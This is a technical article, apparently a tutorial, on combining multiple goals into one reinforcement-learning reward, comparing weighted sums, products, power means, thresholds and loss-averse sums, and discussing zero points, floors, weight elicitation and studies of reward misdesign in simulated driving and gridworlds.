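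An offset gives a softer ordering than strict priority. If the warehouse robot's speed has an offset of 0.5, then at exponent 0 and equal scores of 0.5, a unit of care is worth two units of speed instead of one. Offsets should be positive. El Mabsout and colleagues also allow negative ones, but with their formula an offset of −0.5 would turn a score of 0.8 into 1.6.

The language resembles fuzzy logic but often treats a repeated goal differently. Fuzzy logic commonly multiplies scores without taking a root, so "*A* and *A*" turns a score of 0.5 into 0.25. A power mean leaves it at 0.5, which makes more sense for a degree of success, because stating a goal twice doesn't make it less fulfilled. Fuzzy logic's other common "and", the minimum, also leaves the score unchanged. The root matters even more with many goals. Ten goals at 0.9 have a plain product of 0.35 and a geometric mean of 0.9.

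The drawback is that the placement of brackets affects the result. At exponent 0, "(speed and care) and punctuality" gives punctuality a weight of one half and the other two a quarter each, while "speed and (care and punctuality)" gives speed the half. A designer who wants three equal goals has to combine them in one step, as the lander's specification does.

### What a high score guarantees

If the combined score is high, how badly can any one goal be doing? The worst case is that every other goal scores 1. Putting *n* − 1 perfect scores and one unknown score into an equal-weight power mean with result *y*, and solving for the unknown, gives the minimum-fulfilment bound of El Mabsout and colleagues:

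$$f_{\min} \ge \left( n(y^p - 1) + 1 \right)^{1/p}$$

For the geometric mean, the bound becomes $y^n$.

They illustrate it with two goals and an exponent of −2, and state that a result of 0.9 guarantees each goal at least 0.38. The formula actually guarantees about 0.825, because 2 × 0.9⁻² − 1 is about 1.469, and raising that to the power −1/2 gives 0.825. The figure of 0.38 is correct for a result of 0.5.

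| Rule | Two goals, result 0.9 | Two goals, result 0.5 | Ten goals, result 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Power mean, exponent −2 | 0.825 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The choice of rule hardly affects how well an agent must do on each goal when there are only two goals and the combined score is high. It matters more when the score is mediocre or there are many goals. For example, an agent with ten goals can average 0.9 while completely failing one of them.

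When weights are unequal, a high product guarantees less about the goals with small weights. If a goal has weight *w* and the product is *R*, the goal's score is at least $R^{1/w}$, so at *R* = 0.9 a goal with weight 0.1 could score as low as 0.35. A designer who cares about a minor goal's score should check it directly.

### Thresholds and constraints

A *thresholded lexicographic* rule suits cases where the designer knows what level a goal has to reach. It puts the goals in strict order. The agent first gets as close as it can to the required level on the first goal, and considers the second only to break ties. If care comes first with a threshold of 0.3, a robot that scores 0.01 on speed and 0.3 on care beats one that scores 0.9 on speed and 0.29 on care. Once both robots reach 0.3 on care, extra care makes no difference and the one with the higher speed score wins.

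A *constraint* serves a similar purpose. The agent must make speed as high as possible while keeping care at 0.3 or more. One common way to train on a constraint is to reward the agent with speed + λ × (care − 0.3), raising λ while care is below 0.3 and lowering it when care is above 0.3. At any moment this is a weighted sum, but the weight changes until the constraint holds. A constraint suits the owner of the fragile parcels because it holds care at 0.3, while a product would let it fall below that.

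The two rules behave differently when the agent cannot reach the required level. The constrained problem then has no solution and λ keeps growing, while the lexicographic agent gets as close to the level as it can and may never attend to speed. Both rules require the designer to know the right level in advance. A product can include a similar threshold through a *gate*, a factor that withholds credit for other goals until one goal is met.

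### A sum that punishes losses

A loss-averse sum gives every goal continuous credit but penalises losses more heavily than it rewards gains. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, argue for this approach as a way to balance human values, so that each goal restrains the pursuit of the others. Their function, SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion), transforms each goal's value *x* before adding:

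$$g(x) = \ln(1 + x) \text{ if } x > 0, \qquad g(x) = 1 - e^{-x} \text{ if } x \le 0$$

In SFELLA, zero is the neutral point between gain and loss, whereas a zero score in a product means complete failure. Offsetting a loss of 1 on one goal takes a gain of about 4.6 on another, and offsetting a loss of 2 takes a gain of about 594. A big enough gain can offset any loss, but large losses are almost impossible to offset. When every value is positive, SFELLA ranks outcomes in the same order as the product of the terms 1 + *x*, because adding the logarithms of those terms gives the logarithm of their product.

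The three researchers tested SFELLA in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. In BreakableBottles, one of several toy problems devised by Vamplew and colleagues, the agent must deliver two bottles along a corridor of five squares. Each delivery earns 25 and each step costs 1. An agent carrying both bottles has a 10% chance of dropping one on each square between the ends, and a dropped bottle breaks. A separate safety goal penalises bottles on the ground. The researchers judged the agents by a measure hidden from them, which deducted 50 for every bottle left on the ground at the end.

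The researchers compared SFELLA with a thresholded lexicographic rule that put safety first. They ran 100 trials and trained each agent for 5,000 episodes. Both agents ended at about the same level, but SFELLA did better during training. In some trials, the threshold agent's deliveries stalled around episode 2,000 and didn't catch up until around episode 4,000. When it held two bottles, it couldn't put one down or keep walking without risking a violation of its safety threshold, so it avoided finishing the task.

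SFELLA did worse in this task when the researchers rounded its inputs into coarse steps, which suggests that its advantage came from continuous credit. But the threshold agent did better than SFELLA in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

Another test examined whether loss aversion makes an agent ignore opportunities. The agent had to keep up its food and drink, and could also collect gold. The test compared SFELLA with an earlier loss-averse rule whose credit for gains levels off. When gold was worth 16 times as much per step as food, the agent using SFELLA spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps on gold, compared with 40 under the earlier rule, and gave up only a little food and drink. None of these tests included a product.

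SFELLA needs its inputs on suitable scales, because multiplying all the values by ten changes which losses almost no gain can offset. Smith and colleagues list choosing the scales and the zero point among the open problems. They also warn that an agent with many goals and a very conservative rule might never act, since almost any action harms some goal. They suggest that these may be good times for the agent to ask a person.

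### Which preferences justify a sum or a product

Decision analysts have worked out what preferences a person must have for each formula to be correct. They describe these preferences with a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average number. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed the standard results in the 1970s.

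Suppose the owner's preferences among gambles on speed don't depend on the level of care, and the same holds with the goals swapped. This is *mutual utility independence*. As Panchal, in *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, sets out, the owner's utility must then have the form

$$u = k_1 u_1 + k_2 u_2 + (1 - k_1 - k_2) u_1 u_2$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the utilities of speed and care on their own, each from 0 to 1. The constant $k_1$ is the value of perfect speed with the worst possible care, and $k_2$ is the value of perfect care with the worst possible speed. If the two constants add up to 1, the last term vanishes and the formula is a sum.

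Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, gives the version for three or more goals. Take one goal, and suppose that preferences among gambles on it don't depend on the other goals, and that its trade-off with each other goal doesn't depend on the rest. Then utility is either a weighted sum or

$$1 + k u = (1 + k k_1 u_1)(1 + k k_2 u_2)(1 + k k_3 u_3) \dots$$

The constant *k* is chosen so that *u* equals 1 when every goal is perfect. An analyst can check these conditions by asking about one or two goals at a time. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* describes an application with six attributes in planning for Mexico City's airport.

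One question separates the cases. Offer the owner two gambles:

- Half the days are perfect on both goals, and half fail completely on both.
- Half the days have perfect speed and no care, and half have perfect care and no speed.

Each goal succeeds half the time in both gambles. *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* proves that an owner who is indifferent between the two gambles, and between all similar pairs, has an additive utility. An owner who prefers the first gamble sees the goals as complements, and the constants sum to less than 1. An owner who prefers the second sees them as substitutes, and the constants sum to more than 1.

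A weighted product is the extreme case of complements. It values the first gamble at 0.5 and the second at 0, because both *k* constants are zero and only the term $u_1 u_2$ remains. Its exponents are part of the single-goal utilities, with $u_1 = f_1^{w_1}$, so they have a different role from the *k* constants. The reward is still a product when its exponents sum to 1, whereas *k* constants that sum to 1 turn the utility into a sum.

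Many owners' preferences fall between the extremes. With both *k* constants at 0.3 and utilities equal to the scores, perfect speed without care is worth 0.3 instead of 0, and the steady robot rates higher than the hasty one, at 0.40 to 0.34.

A product is clearly right in one case from health economics. Analysts often value a life by multiplying its length by a number for the quality of health. In *The Zero-Condition*, Miyamoto, Wakker and colleagues (1998) point out that the state of health can't matter when the length is zero. They prove that this *zero-condition*, along with indifference between a certain lifespan and a gamble with the same average, is enough to justify the formula. A robot designer can check, for each goal, whether the others really stop mattering when it scores 0. If a smashed parcel still has some value for arriving early, a pure product is wrong.

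In Panchal's fire department example, taken from Keeney and Raiffa, the goals are substitutes. They are measured by the arrival times of the first and second ladder trucks. The utility, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is $0.81u_1 + 0.34u_2 - 0.15u_1u_2$. A faster second truck is worth most when the first is late. A product would make it worth least in that case, so a product would be a poor reward for backup systems.

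Products also need a lower limit on their scores. If care scored below zero, extra speed would lower the reward, and two negative scores would multiply into a positive one. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* proves more generally that, under its independence conditions, a utility with no upper or lower limit must either reverse some preferences in this way or be a sum.

### Choosing a rule

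| What the goals are like | Rule to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gains on one fully repay losses on another | Weighted sum | Neglects a goal whenever that pays |
| All are essential, partial success counts, and 0 really means worthless | Weighted product | No credit for anything while one goal is at 0 |
| The worst-served goal matters most | Negative exponent or minimum | Little credit for progress elsewhere |
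| One success is enough, or the goals back each other up | "Or", or Keeney–Raiffa with constants above 1 in total | Abandons one of the goals |
| One goal has a known required level | Constraint or threshold | Paralysis, or a level that is out of reach |
| Values fall on both sides of a neutral point | Loss-averse sum | Depends heavily on scale |

Designers can mix these rules. A robot might maximise the product of speed and punctuality under a constraint on collisions, for example.

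A plain sum is the right formula for an owner who pays for delays and broken parcels out of the same account. If each score is proportional to the money saved, and the hasty and steady robots save the same amount, then the product wrongly gives the steady one a higher reward.

Sums are also easier to train on. The agent still gets credit for driving well when its care score is 0. The average of a weighted sum over many days also equals the weighted sum of the averages, so ordinary algorithms work. Kim and colleagues note that other power means of the total rewards need specialised algorithms.

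The usual complaint about sums is that they let an agent neglect a goal, but this depends partly on how the designer scores the goals. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) starts from a standard result: if the trade-offs among any group of goals don't depend on the other goals, some sum can reproduce the person's ranking of definite outcomes. A sum of logarithms, for example, gives the same ranking as a product. A designer can therefore keep the sum and change the curve of each score, as SFELLA does.

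There is also some evidence that the choice of rule sometimes makes no detectable difference. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) trained language models on about a dozen principles, such as factuality and conciseness, each scored by a separate model, and compared seven ways to combine the scores, including a weighted sum, the minimum and the geometric mean. All seven beat a single overall score, but when GPT-4-Turbo judged the resulting versions of GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, the differences between the rules were indistinguishable from noise.

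A small model may be unable to exploit the differences between rules. The ratings for some principles were also fairly strongly correlated, and a sum and a product reward similar behaviour when goals rise and fall together.

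## How to score each goal, and where to put zero

A robot's sensors might measure speed in metres per second and count cracked parcels, and a designer has to convert those readings to scores from 0 to 1 before multiplying them. With a weighted product, the most important choice in this conversion is which reading scores 0.

### From a measurement to a score

The simplest mapping is a straight line clipped at 0 and 1, like the speed score in the DeepMind running task. The score goes from 0 at one reading, *A*, to 1 at another, *B*, and stays constant beyond either end.

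Industrial statisticians use more flexible mappings, which they call *desirability functions*. Edwin Harrington introduced them in 1965 for quality control, where a product has to meet several specifications at once. George Derringer and Ronald Suich published a simpler version in 1980, which Kuhn (2016), in *The desirability Package*, implements as software. When more is better, the score between *A* and *B* is

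$$f = \left( \frac{y - A}{B - A} \right)^s$$

where *y* is the reading. The score is 0 below *A* and 1 above *B*. When less is better, the curve runs the other way. When the goal is to hit a target, one curve rises to the target and another falls away from it, each with its own exponent. The exponent *s* sets how harshly the curve treats middling readings: a reading halfway between *A* and *B* scores 0.25 if *s* is 2, and 0.71 if *s* is 0.5.

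In the formula above, raising the score to the weight *w* just multiplies the two exponents, *s* and *w*. A goal with *s* = 2 and a weight of 0.3 therefore affects the product exactly as one with *s* = 1 and a weight of 0.6 does, so tuning both is wasted effort. Frommann says that designers using desirability functions must set both shape exponents and weights, and that the two have different meanings, which is true of Frommann's own curve, 1 − *c*².

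Harrington's curve for a more-is-better goal is exp(−exp(−*a* − *by*)), an S-shape that never quite reaches 0 or 1. The designer can set *a* and *b* by choosing scores for two readings, and an R function listed on RDocumentation takes its inputs this way. If a speed of 1 metre per second should score 0.2 and 2 metres per second should score 0.8, *a* is about −2.45 and *b* about 1.98. A standstill then scores about 0.000009, which is hard to tell from 0 in practice.

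For a target *T*, Harrington used exp(−*e*), where the error *e* is |(*y* − *T*)/*b*| raised to a power *n*. Park and colleagues' scores for simulated human figures have a similar form. Multiplying exponentials adds up their exponents, so

$$R = e^{-(w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + \dots)}$$

and the product ranks definite outcomes exactly as a weighted sum of the errors would. If *n* is 1, a centimetre of error in one place always trades for the same amount of error in another, however large either has become. The designer has chosen a product and got a sum's fixed exchange rate, at least when measured in centimetres. With *n* = 2 the larger error does count for more, but a plain sum of squared errors would have the same effect.

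Some penalties have no upper limit. El Mabsout, Mysore and colleagues (2023), in *Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation*, train drones with penalties for jerky control and turn each penalty *L* into the score *h*/(*h* + *L*). The score is 1 when there is no penalty and 0.5 when the penalty equals the threshold *h*. They chose the thresholds so that unacceptable behaviour would score near 0. The score falls slowly as the penalty grows. At ten times the threshold it is 0.09, compared with 0.00005 for exp(−*L*/*h*), so even a very bad policy scores visibly higher when it improves slightly.

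They also include the estimated return as a factor. Each step's reward is at most 1, so the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), and multiplying it by 1 − γ scales it to between 0 and 1.

### Rescaling is harmless, but shifting isn't

The common claim that weighted products need no normalisation is correct about scale but leaves out the zero point. Fan and colleagues, for instance, write that the relative scales of the rewards "do not need to be tuned during reward shaping".

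Suppose a designer multiplies every score on goal 2 by a positive constant *c*. An option's product becomes

$$f_1^{w_1} (c f_2)^{w_2} = c^{w_2} R$$

Every option's product changes by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Now suppose the designer adds a positive constant *b* instead. As long as $f_2$ is above 0, the product becomes

$$f_1^{w_1} (f_2 + b)^{w_2} = R \left( 1 + \frac{b}{f_2} \right)^{w_2}$$

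This time the extra factor depends on the option, and it is largest where $f_2$ is lowest. Adding a constant therefore favours options that neglect goal 2, sometimes by enough to reverse the ranking. Take two options with equal weights, one scoring (0.9, 0.2) and the other (0.5, 0.4):

| Change to the second score | First option's product | Second option's product | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.45 | Second |
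| Halve it | 0.30 | 0.32 | Second |
| Replace *x* with (*x* + 1)/2 | 0.73 | 0.59 | First |

The last rule halves the score and then adds 0.5. Halving doesn't change the result, so the addition must reverse it. Adding anything over 0.05 to the original second scores is enough to do this.

Under a weighted sum, by contrast, adding a constant to every score on one goal adds the same amount to every total, so the ranking doesn't change. A designer who switches to a product has to decide where to put each goal's zero, but can ignore the scale of its scores.

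The claim about normalisation probably persists because many everyday units share a zero, as pounds and kilograms do. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros, so switching between them can change which option wins. Suppose a plant nursery wants a van that makes many deliveries and keeps the plants warm, and weights the two goals equally. One van makes 9 deliveries at 2 °C and another makes 5 at 4 °C. The products are 18 and 20, so the second van wins. In Fahrenheit, the temperatures are 35.6 and 39.2 and the products are about 320 and 196, so the first van wins.

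Dividing by *B* − *A* in the Derringer–Suich formula rescales the score. The reading that scores 1 therefore affects the ranking only by setting where the score stops rising, while the reading that scores 0 affects every comparison.

Moving the zeros down far enough makes a product behave almost like a sum. Rescaling both of the hasty robot's scores to (*x* + 1)/2 lowers its exchange rate at equal weights from 9 to about 1.7. Adding a larger constant to *x* brings the rate closer to 1, the rate for a sum. The priority offset in Fulfillment Priority Logic deliberately shifts the zeros in this way, and (*x* + 1)/2 corresponds to an offset of 1.

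### Nash's answer to the zero problem

The same difficulty arises in bargaining, and Nash addresses it explicitly in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He describes each person's preferences with a utility function, but if *u* describes someone's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. The outcome with the largest product of two people's utilities could therefore depend on the arbitrary choice of *b*. Nash fixes *b* by giving the outcome of no cooperation a utility of zero. The multiplier *a* remains arbitrary, but it doesn't affect which outcome has the largest product.

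Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out four axioms that together single out Nash's rule:

- *Pareto optimality*: the selected agreement is on the Pareto front.
- *Symmetry*: if the bargainers' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- *Scale invariance*: replacing someone's utility *u* with *au* + *b* doesn't change which agreement the rule selects.
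- *Contraction independence*: if some agreements turn out to be unavailable but the selected one remains, it stays selected.

The only rule that satisfies all four maximises

$$(x_1 - d_1)(x_2 - d_2)$$

where *x* is what each person gets from the agreement and *d*, the *disagreement point*, is what each gets if talks fail. The name "scale invariance" is a little misleading here, because the axiom covers shifts as well. Adding a constant to someone's utility adds it to both *x* and *d*, and the subtraction cancels it. The nursery could get the same protection by choosing a temperature that counts as worthless, say freezing, and subtracting it before multiplying. The two temperatures would then be 2 and 4 degrees above freezing, or 3.6 and 7.2 in Fahrenheit, and the second van would win either way.

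The proof uses units that put failed talks at (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product of gains at (1, 1). No available agreement can then have gains that total more than 2. If one did, the bargainers could draw lots between it and (1, 1), with the odds heavily on (1, 1), and the product of their expected gains would exceed 1, the maximum. The available agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set that also has no total above 2. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, (1, 1) is selected from this larger set. By contraction independence, it is still selected when the added agreements are removed.

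Kıbrıs notes that contraction independence is controversial, which led to a rival rule that also depends on the most each person could hope to get. Dropping symmetry instead gives the weighted Nash rules, in which each person's gain has an exponent representing their bargaining power, and the exponents sum to 1. This is the weighted product again, with the bargaining powers as weights and the disagreement point setting the zero points.

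The shape of a score curve can also act as bargaining power. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, the European Union and a country that wants to join bargain over a tariff *t* between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is 1 − *t*, the country's is *t*, and they settle on 1/2. If the country is more averse to risk, with a payoff of √*t*, they settle on 1/3. The square root halves the exponent on *t*, so the result is the same as giving the Union two thirds of the bargaining power.

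A goal with a better fallback, and so a higher zero, also gets more effort. Suppose speed and care have equal weights, the robot has one unit of effort to split between them, and each score equals the effort spent on that goal. If both zeros are at 0, the robot splits its effort equally. If care's zero is raised to 0.4, the robot maximises speed × (care − 0.4), so it spends 0.3 on speed and 0.7 on care. The robot gives each goal enough effort to reach its zero, then divides the rest according to the weights.

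Setting care's zero at 0.3 can fix the problem with the fragile parcels, whose owner needed care to stay at 0.3 or above. With weights of 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for care, care fell to 0.15 when the effort it required doubled. With the zero at 0.3, the robot uses 0.6 of its effort to reach that level and splits the remaining 0.4 between speed and care in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3, so speed ends at 0.28 and care at 0.36. But every policy with care below 0.3 now gets zero reward, so a robot that starts training below that level gets no signal about how to improve.

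### What goes wrong with negative scores

If one goal's score is negative, improving the others lowers the reward. The comments in EthicsAI's *Source code for smartgrid.rewards.numeric.differentiated.multi_objective_product* describe this problem in a smart-grid simulator, where the reward multiplies a comfort score from 0 to 1 by an over-consumption score from −1 to 1. An over-consumption score of −0.9 and a comfort score of 0.1 are both very low, but they would give a reward of −0.09, which is higher than the −0.9 that a comfort score of 1 would give.

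Weights add another problem, because most fractional powers of a negative number aren't real numbers. Most software would return an error or a missing value for the square root of −0.09.

EthicsAI's code avoids negative products by mapping over-consumption onto the range from 0 to 1 with (*x* + 1)/2. The −0.9 becomes 0.05 and the product becomes 0.005. This also moves the zero point, so that only the worst possible over-consumption scores 0 and the old midpoint scores 0.5. Clipping negative scores to 0 would also keep the product in range, but it would give different rewards. With comfort at 0.9 and over-consumption at −0.5, the reward is about 0.23 with remapping and 0 with clipping. The choice depends on whether comfort still has value at that level of consumption.

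### The floor sets the price of neglect

A *floor*, such as the small constant in the quadrotor reward, keeps a score from reaching 0. Its size determines how much reward an agent still earns if it gives up on a goal.

Suppose two goals have equal weights, and the robot abandons care while fully meeting the speed goal. Its reward is the square root of the floor. With a floor of 0.01, that is 0.1, so a robot that could otherwise score only 0.09 on both goals does better by abandoning one. With a floor of one in a million, the reward for abandoning care is 0.001, which is lower than for almost any attempt at both goals. To keep the reward for abandoning a goal to at most 0.05, a designer should set the floor no higher than 0.05², or 0.0025. If the abandoned goal has a small weight, the same floor gives a much higher reward.

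Very low floors have their own costs. The table shows what happens when the designer adds the floor to the care score, with equal weights:

| Floor | Reward for full speed and no care | Gain from raising speed from 0.5 to 0.6 with no care | Reward for full speed if care wrongly reads 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.105 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0007 | 0.033 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.00007 | 0.032 |

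At the lowest floor, a robot that hasn't yet learned to be careful gets almost no credit for learning to drive, and a tiny sensor error multiplies its reward by about 32. If the designer uses the logarithm of the product as the reward, the floor instead sets the penalty for total failure on a goal. At a weight of 0.5, that penalty is 2.3 with a floor of 0.01 and 6.9 with a floor of one in a million.

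The way the designer applies the floor also matters. Adding it to every score preserves their order, but using the larger of the score and the floor creates a flat stretch where improvement earns nothing. Kuhn's package offers a third method because, with many goals, it can be hard to find any solution that is acceptable on all of them. This option replaces only scores of exactly 0 with a chosen tolerance, so a failing result can score higher than a barely acceptable one. In Kuhn's main example, a chemical reaction scores 0 if it converts 80% or less of its ingredients and 1 if it converts 97%. With a tolerance of 0.01, a conversion of 70% would score 0.01, while a conversion of 80.085% would score 0.005. An analyst comparing a few recipes might never notice, but a learning agent just above 80% could earn more by letting conversion fall to 80% or less.

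Other software builds the floor into the curve. The statistics program JMP doesn't let the designer set a curve's low and high points to exactly 0 or 1, according to its manual page *Construction of Desirability Functions*. *Multi-Objective Optimization and Hyperparameter Tuning With Desirability Functions* (Bartz-Beielstein, 2025) presents a Python version of Kuhn's package for tasks such as tuning neural networks. It includes an example of an S-shaped curve that never goes below 0.0067.

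### Choosing a zero point, and signs of a bad one

A goal's zero naturally belongs at the level where success on the other goals stops mattering, which is often much better than the worst possible level. Suppose a shop cancels its contract if fewer than 90% of parcels arrive intact. A hasty robot scores 0.9 for speed and delivers 92% intact, while a steady one scores 0.5 and delivers 98% intact. If the care score is the fraction intact, the equal-weight products are 0.91 and 0.70, and the hasty robot wins. If the care score instead runs from 0 at 90% intact to 1 at 100%, the products are 0.42 and 0.63, and the steady robot wins. When policies that the owner considers very different get nearly the same score on a goal, its zero is probably too low.

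If zero is set too high, most of what the agent tries scores 0. *Multiple responses*, from the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, reproduces Derringer and Suich's data on tyre rubber. Each batch had to score above 120 for resistance to abrasion and above 1,000 for stiffness, and between 400 and 600 for stretch before breaking and between 60 and 75 for hardness. With zero set at those limits, 18 of the 20 test batches score 0 overall.

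Six of the 20 batches used the same recipe. All six passed on the other three properties, but their stretch readings were 380, 380, 390, 390, 430 and 430, so four of the six score 0. The statisticians avoided this problem by fitting smooth equations to the data and scoring the predictions, and they found a recipe with a predicted overall score of 0.596. A reinforcement learning agent usually has to learn from the individual readings, and here most of them would give it a reward of 0.

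Govaerts and Le Bailly de Tilleghem (2005) warn in *Distribution of Desirability Index in Multicriteria Optimization using Desirability Functions* that scoring an average reading generally gives a different answer from averaging the scores. The six batches also show this. Their average stretch is exactly 400, which scores 0. With a target of 500, the two readings of 430 score 0.3 each and the other four score 0, so the average score is 0.1.

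Govaerts and Le Bailly de Tilleghem suggest asking a specialist for the two readings beyond which further change makes no difference. Their S-shaped curve then gives about 0.02 at the bad reading and 0.98 at the good one. If the specialist can't name these readings, they centre the curve on the average of a small sample, so that an average reading scores 0.5. A riskier shortcut is to give 0 to the worst reading in the sample and 1 to the best. If there are only two options and each wins on one goal, each scores 0 on a goal it loses, so the product is 0 for both, however good they are.

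SigmaXL's *Multiple Response Optimization*, another software manual, suggests relaxing the requirements if the best solution found has an overall score of 0. If the score is 1, the problem was probably too easy, and tighter requirements or higher weights may help. For a learning agent, it makes sense to run the same check before training by scoring an untrained policy and a few simple hand-written ones, because the agent has nothing to learn from if they all earn 0.

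It also helps to record every goal's score separately, because an overall 0 doesn't show what caused it. In one example in Kuhn's manual, a set of conditions scores 0.064 for conversion and 0.06 for thermal activity. These should combine to about 0.062, but the printed result is two zeros. The software seems to have treated the two readings as separate experiments and scored each on both curves, and each reading scores 0 on the curve meant for the other.

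Missing readings also need a score. Kuhn's package uses the goal's average score over its range, which is 0.5 if the score follows a straight line. That is reasonable for an analyst with an incomplete spreadsheet, but it would give a robot that scores 0.1 for care a higher reward if its care sensor stopped working. A designer training an agent should therefore give missing readings a low score.

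## Setting the weights by hand, and what making them sum to one does

Once every goal has a score, the designer has to choose the weights. Few warehouse owners could say whether care deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.4, because the weight is an exponent and has no everyday meaning. The designer can instead ask owners which of two days' deliveries they would prefer, which most could answer, and work out the weights from their answers.

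### From a comparison to a weight

Suppose the designer describes a day that scores 0.8 for speed and 0.4 for care, then lowers speed to 0.5 and asks how good care would have to be to make up for it. (It's best to put the question in parcels per hour and breakages, since a care score of 0.4 means no more to the owner than an exponent does.) The owner's answer corresponds to a care score of 0.8. The outcomes (0.8, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.8) must then have the same product:

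$$0.8^{w_1} \times 0.4^{w_2} = 0.5^{w_1} \times 0.8^{w_2}$$

Taking logarithms and collecting terms gives

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = \frac{\log(0.8/0.4)}{\log(0.8/0.5)} \approx 1.47$$

If the weights sum to 1, speed gets a weight of about 0.60 and care gets about 0.40. For a weighted sum, the same answer gives $0.3 w_1 = 0.4 w_2$, so speed gets about 0.57.

The weights are almost the same, and both formulas now tie the two outcomes the owner was asked about. They still disagree about others:

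| Outcome (speed, care) | Weighted product | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| (0.5, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| (1, 0.2) | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Hasty (0.9, 0.1) | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Steady (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

One comparison sets the weights, and a second can test the formula. In the second, the owner says how far care could fall on a day of perfect speed before they would prefer one of the first two outcomes. The sum implies 0.13 and the product implies 0.29. If the owner answers 0.2, neither formula fits, and a power mean with an exponent between 0 and 1 would fit better.

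The designer should also check the exchange rates at scores the robot is likely to reach. With these weights, a small gain in care is worth a gain in speed 1.36 times as large at (0.8, 0.4), 0.42 times as large at (0.5, 0.8), and 6.1 times as large at the hasty robot's scores. Under the sum, the rate is 0.75 everywhere. If the owner accepts the first two rates but finds the third absurd, changing the weights won't help, because that multiplies every exchange rate by the same factor. The designer has to change a score curve or choose another rule.

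Owners' answers are rough. If this owner had said 0.7 or 0.9 instead of 0.8, speed's weight would have been 0.54 or 0.63. Several comparisons are safer than one, and a program can fit the weights to many of them. With more than two goals, the designer can vary two at a time and keep the rest fixed, because the fixed goals multiply both sides by the same factor, which cancels. Three goals need at least two comparisons, and ten need at least nine.

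### Would the car rather crash or stay parked?

Comparing outcomes can also expose faults in a finished reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training simulated cars and examined ten of the rewards closely. They compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both totals for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave the car that crashed the higher total.

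Knox reproduces one of the seven reward functions on a lecture slide in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. It adds up to 1 per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset a crash.

The other two rewards ranked parking above crashing but failed a test with a gamble. The slides give an example with a reward of 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A policy that arrives 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 4, which beats staying parked. If *p* is the chance of arriving, driving and staying parked score the same when 10*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 0, which gives *p* = 5/6. The agent therefore does better by driving if it would crash on fewer than one trip in six.

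Knox and colleagues converted each reward's tolerance into kilometres per crash and compared it with rough estimates for human drivers. None of the nine rewards required the car to drive as safely as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest allowed it to crash about 2,000 times as often as such a driver. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Leniency can also be practical, because a car that is penalised heavily for every crash early in training may learn never to move. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true size as the car improves.

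A product can fail the same tests. Suppose a designer scores whole drives for progress and safety, with equal weights and a floor of 0.01. The parked car scores (0.01, 1), for a product of 0.1. The car that crashes halfway scores (0.5, 0.01), for a product of 0.07. The parked car correctly scores higher, but only slightly, and the order reverses if progress has a weight above about 0.54. The product also rewards taking far too much risk. A perfect drive scores 1, so at equal weights a car with a 96% chance of crashing halfway still scores better on average by setting off than by staying parked.

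Raising the weight on safety helps little. Even at 0.99, driving earns a higher average product than staying parked until the chance of a crash reaches about 4.5%. If the reward lies between 0 and 1 and the agent maximises its average, staying parked would have to earn almost as much as a perfect drive to limit the tolerated risk to one crash in a million trips. A constraint on collisions would express that requirement more naturally.

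### Tuning by trial and error

Most designers skip these calculations. They pick weights, train the agent, watch what it does and adjust. All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had designed a linear reward and tuned it this way. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

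Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design a reward function. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 were doctoral students. They had to train an agent on a small grid to go without hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Food was in one corner and water in another, the agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and thirst returned at random. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

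Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was not the intended one in every layout. The rewards usually worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and often failed when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed but thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The agent adds up its rewards over time, and its best policy under this reward was to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, although each number looks sensible as a judgement of a single moment. About 83% of the participants reasoned about how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards would accumulate.

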